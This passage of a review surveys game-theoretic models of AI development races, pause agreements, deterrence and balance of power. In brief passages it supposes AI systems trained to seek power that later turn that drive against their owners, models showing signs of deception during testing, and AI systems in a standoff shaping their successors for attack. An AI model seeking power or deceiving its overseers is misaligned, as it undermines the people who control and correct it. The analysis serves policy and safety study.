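A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has little reason to take risks for an advantage it may not need, but a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader must worry about a close rival. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. And if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can sometimes lower the risk, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win when they have many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability differences of up to six times the gain from carelessness, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with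 two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

The result on information complicates the case for arms control, because inspectors would have to tell rivals more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements require. Their model doesn't include treaties, so it can't show whether the benefit of inspection would outweigh the extra temptation to race.

Later models let teams choose repeatedly between safe and careless development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a project needs a fixed number of steps, and safe development costs more and takes longer. A team's chance of a personal setback is proportional to how often it ignores precautions, so if ignoring them every time carries a 60 percent risk, ignoring them half the time carries 30 percent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which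 two teams also share the AI market according to their speed. If carelessness makes one team 50 percent faster, it gets 60 percent of that market and its careful rival gets 40 percent, even before either reaches the final prize.

People seem to respond to these incentives even when they bear the risk themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent. This supports the worry about close races, since somebody in a close race is always slightly behind. But the participants could lose only their winnings. Real developers might be more careful because their own lives would be at stake, or less careful because they would also be risking other people's lives.

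### Whether rivals would agree to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would be in the interest of each of two countries to stop developing superintelligence. In the paper's model, a country that wins after pausing to maximise safety causes no catastrophe, while one that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. The researchers base the 15 percent on surveys of AI experts, but the results of those surveys vary widely and concern different kinds of disaster.

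The decision depends mainly on *C*, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. In one version, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If the countries are level, the formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
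- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one country instead has a lead, and would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 1.4. The country behind joins the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. At a *C* of 3, level rivals could keep a pause if they trusted each other, but in an unequal pair the leader would pause and the follower would race. Equality can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes it harder for either side to slow down alone.

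The prospect of a standoff could help too, because coming second would no longer mean losing everything. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, countries that are level in the race can agree to pause once *C* is above about 0.8 instead of 1.6. However, Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one country succeeds. A standoff requires the loser to go on to build its own superintelligence, a possibility they acknowledge, and this would add another chance of losing control.

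They also argue that countries increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, expert warnings and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are weak evidence that governments would accept a pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, still argue that it risks losing ground to competitors.

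*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar case with a simple game. Each of two countries gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races.

The argument is stronger if one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of racing when the country races and a 20 percent chance when it doesn't, racing is worth 1.4 on average and restraint is worth 2.4. The paper predicts this kind of effect, because a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too. The size of the effect is unknown, and it matters more than the exact payoffs in the game.

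### Balance against time for safety

Efforts to prevent a single winner can leave developers too little time to make any system safe. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a second system can survive if it starts close enough behind the first, but in the race model, having a competitor that close makes the leader cut its precautions.

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A leader with a 60-day lead could spend almost 33 days on extra safety work and still be able to disable its rival. If it spent 40 days, its lead would shrink to 20 and the rival would survive. A carefully checked system would then be in a standoff with one that might not have been checked at all. If a government had instead helped the second company to within 15 days of the first, the leader could have spent at most 15 days on extra safety work before losing first place.

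Safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if progress goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Tests are also of little use unless developers can act on the results, for example by delaying the release of a new model that shows signs of deception.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could spend part of its lead on safety if necessary and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. His argument follows the race model, in which a larger lead allows more caution. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China would let the United States get that far ahead without a preventive war. It adds that an American monopoly could empower dictators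 inside the country, and that the government might not use its lead for safety.

Balance need not reduce safety so much if people expect it in advance. In the race model, halving both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's safety unchanged. A company that expects to survive in second place has less reason to take desperate risks, as Millidge argued about markets with many AIs. A government might therefore make the race safer by helping a second developer catch up, if it also convinces both developers that neither can dominate the other. If both still believe the winner will take everything, the help will probably make the race more dangerous.

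Some people may consider defeat worse than disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the race model, their enmity would be at least 1, so they might have little room for caution even with a fairly large lead.

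### Time that rewards power-seeking

Deterrence could give developers more time by making them afraid to rush ahead. *Against racing to AGI* describes this as a real advantage of the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction plan, since researchers could use the time to improve alignment and governments could use it to reach agreements. The paper predicts that the delay would be temporary. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers might eventually be able to build dangerous systems without the large data centres that rivals know how to sabotage.

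But a long period of deterrence could change what developers want from AI. To compete, each country would need systems that strongly favoured it, watched its rivals closely and pushed back against them in every way short of open war. Developers would therefore have reason to train systems that seek power, and systems that learned to do this against their owners' enemies might later do it against their owners. The paper adds that countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse deterrence would make the problem. It does not settle whether deterrence would increase or reduce misalignment overall.

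For example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic alignment failure starts at 20 percent, and each year of research reduces it by a tenth. If rivalry also raises it by 5 percent of its current level each year, the chance falls to about 11 percent after ten years. If rivalry raises it by 15 percent instead, the chance grows to about 28 percent, so the extra time has increased the risk.

The same pressure could continue in a standoff between AI systems, where each would have to choose which abilities to give its successors. Without a secure second strike, even an aligned system might decide that a gentle successor would be too vulnerable to attack.

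### How writers weigh the whole

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powerful systems to one, but they leave out any yearly risk of war after the first encounter. Including that risk wouldn't necessarily reverse their preference, since they also think a single winner could easily be misaligned, but it would make the preference depend on how long the systems had to coexist.

Armstrong and colleagues favour fewer teams and less hostility between them. Their most practical suggestion for reducing the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Mergers could leave the world with a single AI project, but their model covers only the building of the first AI, so it can't be used to compare a world with one system to a world with several. Duettmann, by contrast, thinks several centres of power might be the lesser evil.

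*Against racing to AGI* argues against a race to dominate the world and calls international cooperation essential. It would keep deterrence as an option, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was close. Aschenbrenner also wanted an international safety regime, but he thought one country had to get ahead first. The main disagreement is whether a country can gain a large lead without provoking a war or losing control of its own AI.

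Cooperation on safety research may be easier to defend than any particular balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that such research could succeed even if limits on AI development failed, because whoever deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. Better alignment would make a single winner less dangerous, and it would make the systems in a standoff less likely to be hostile to people from the start.
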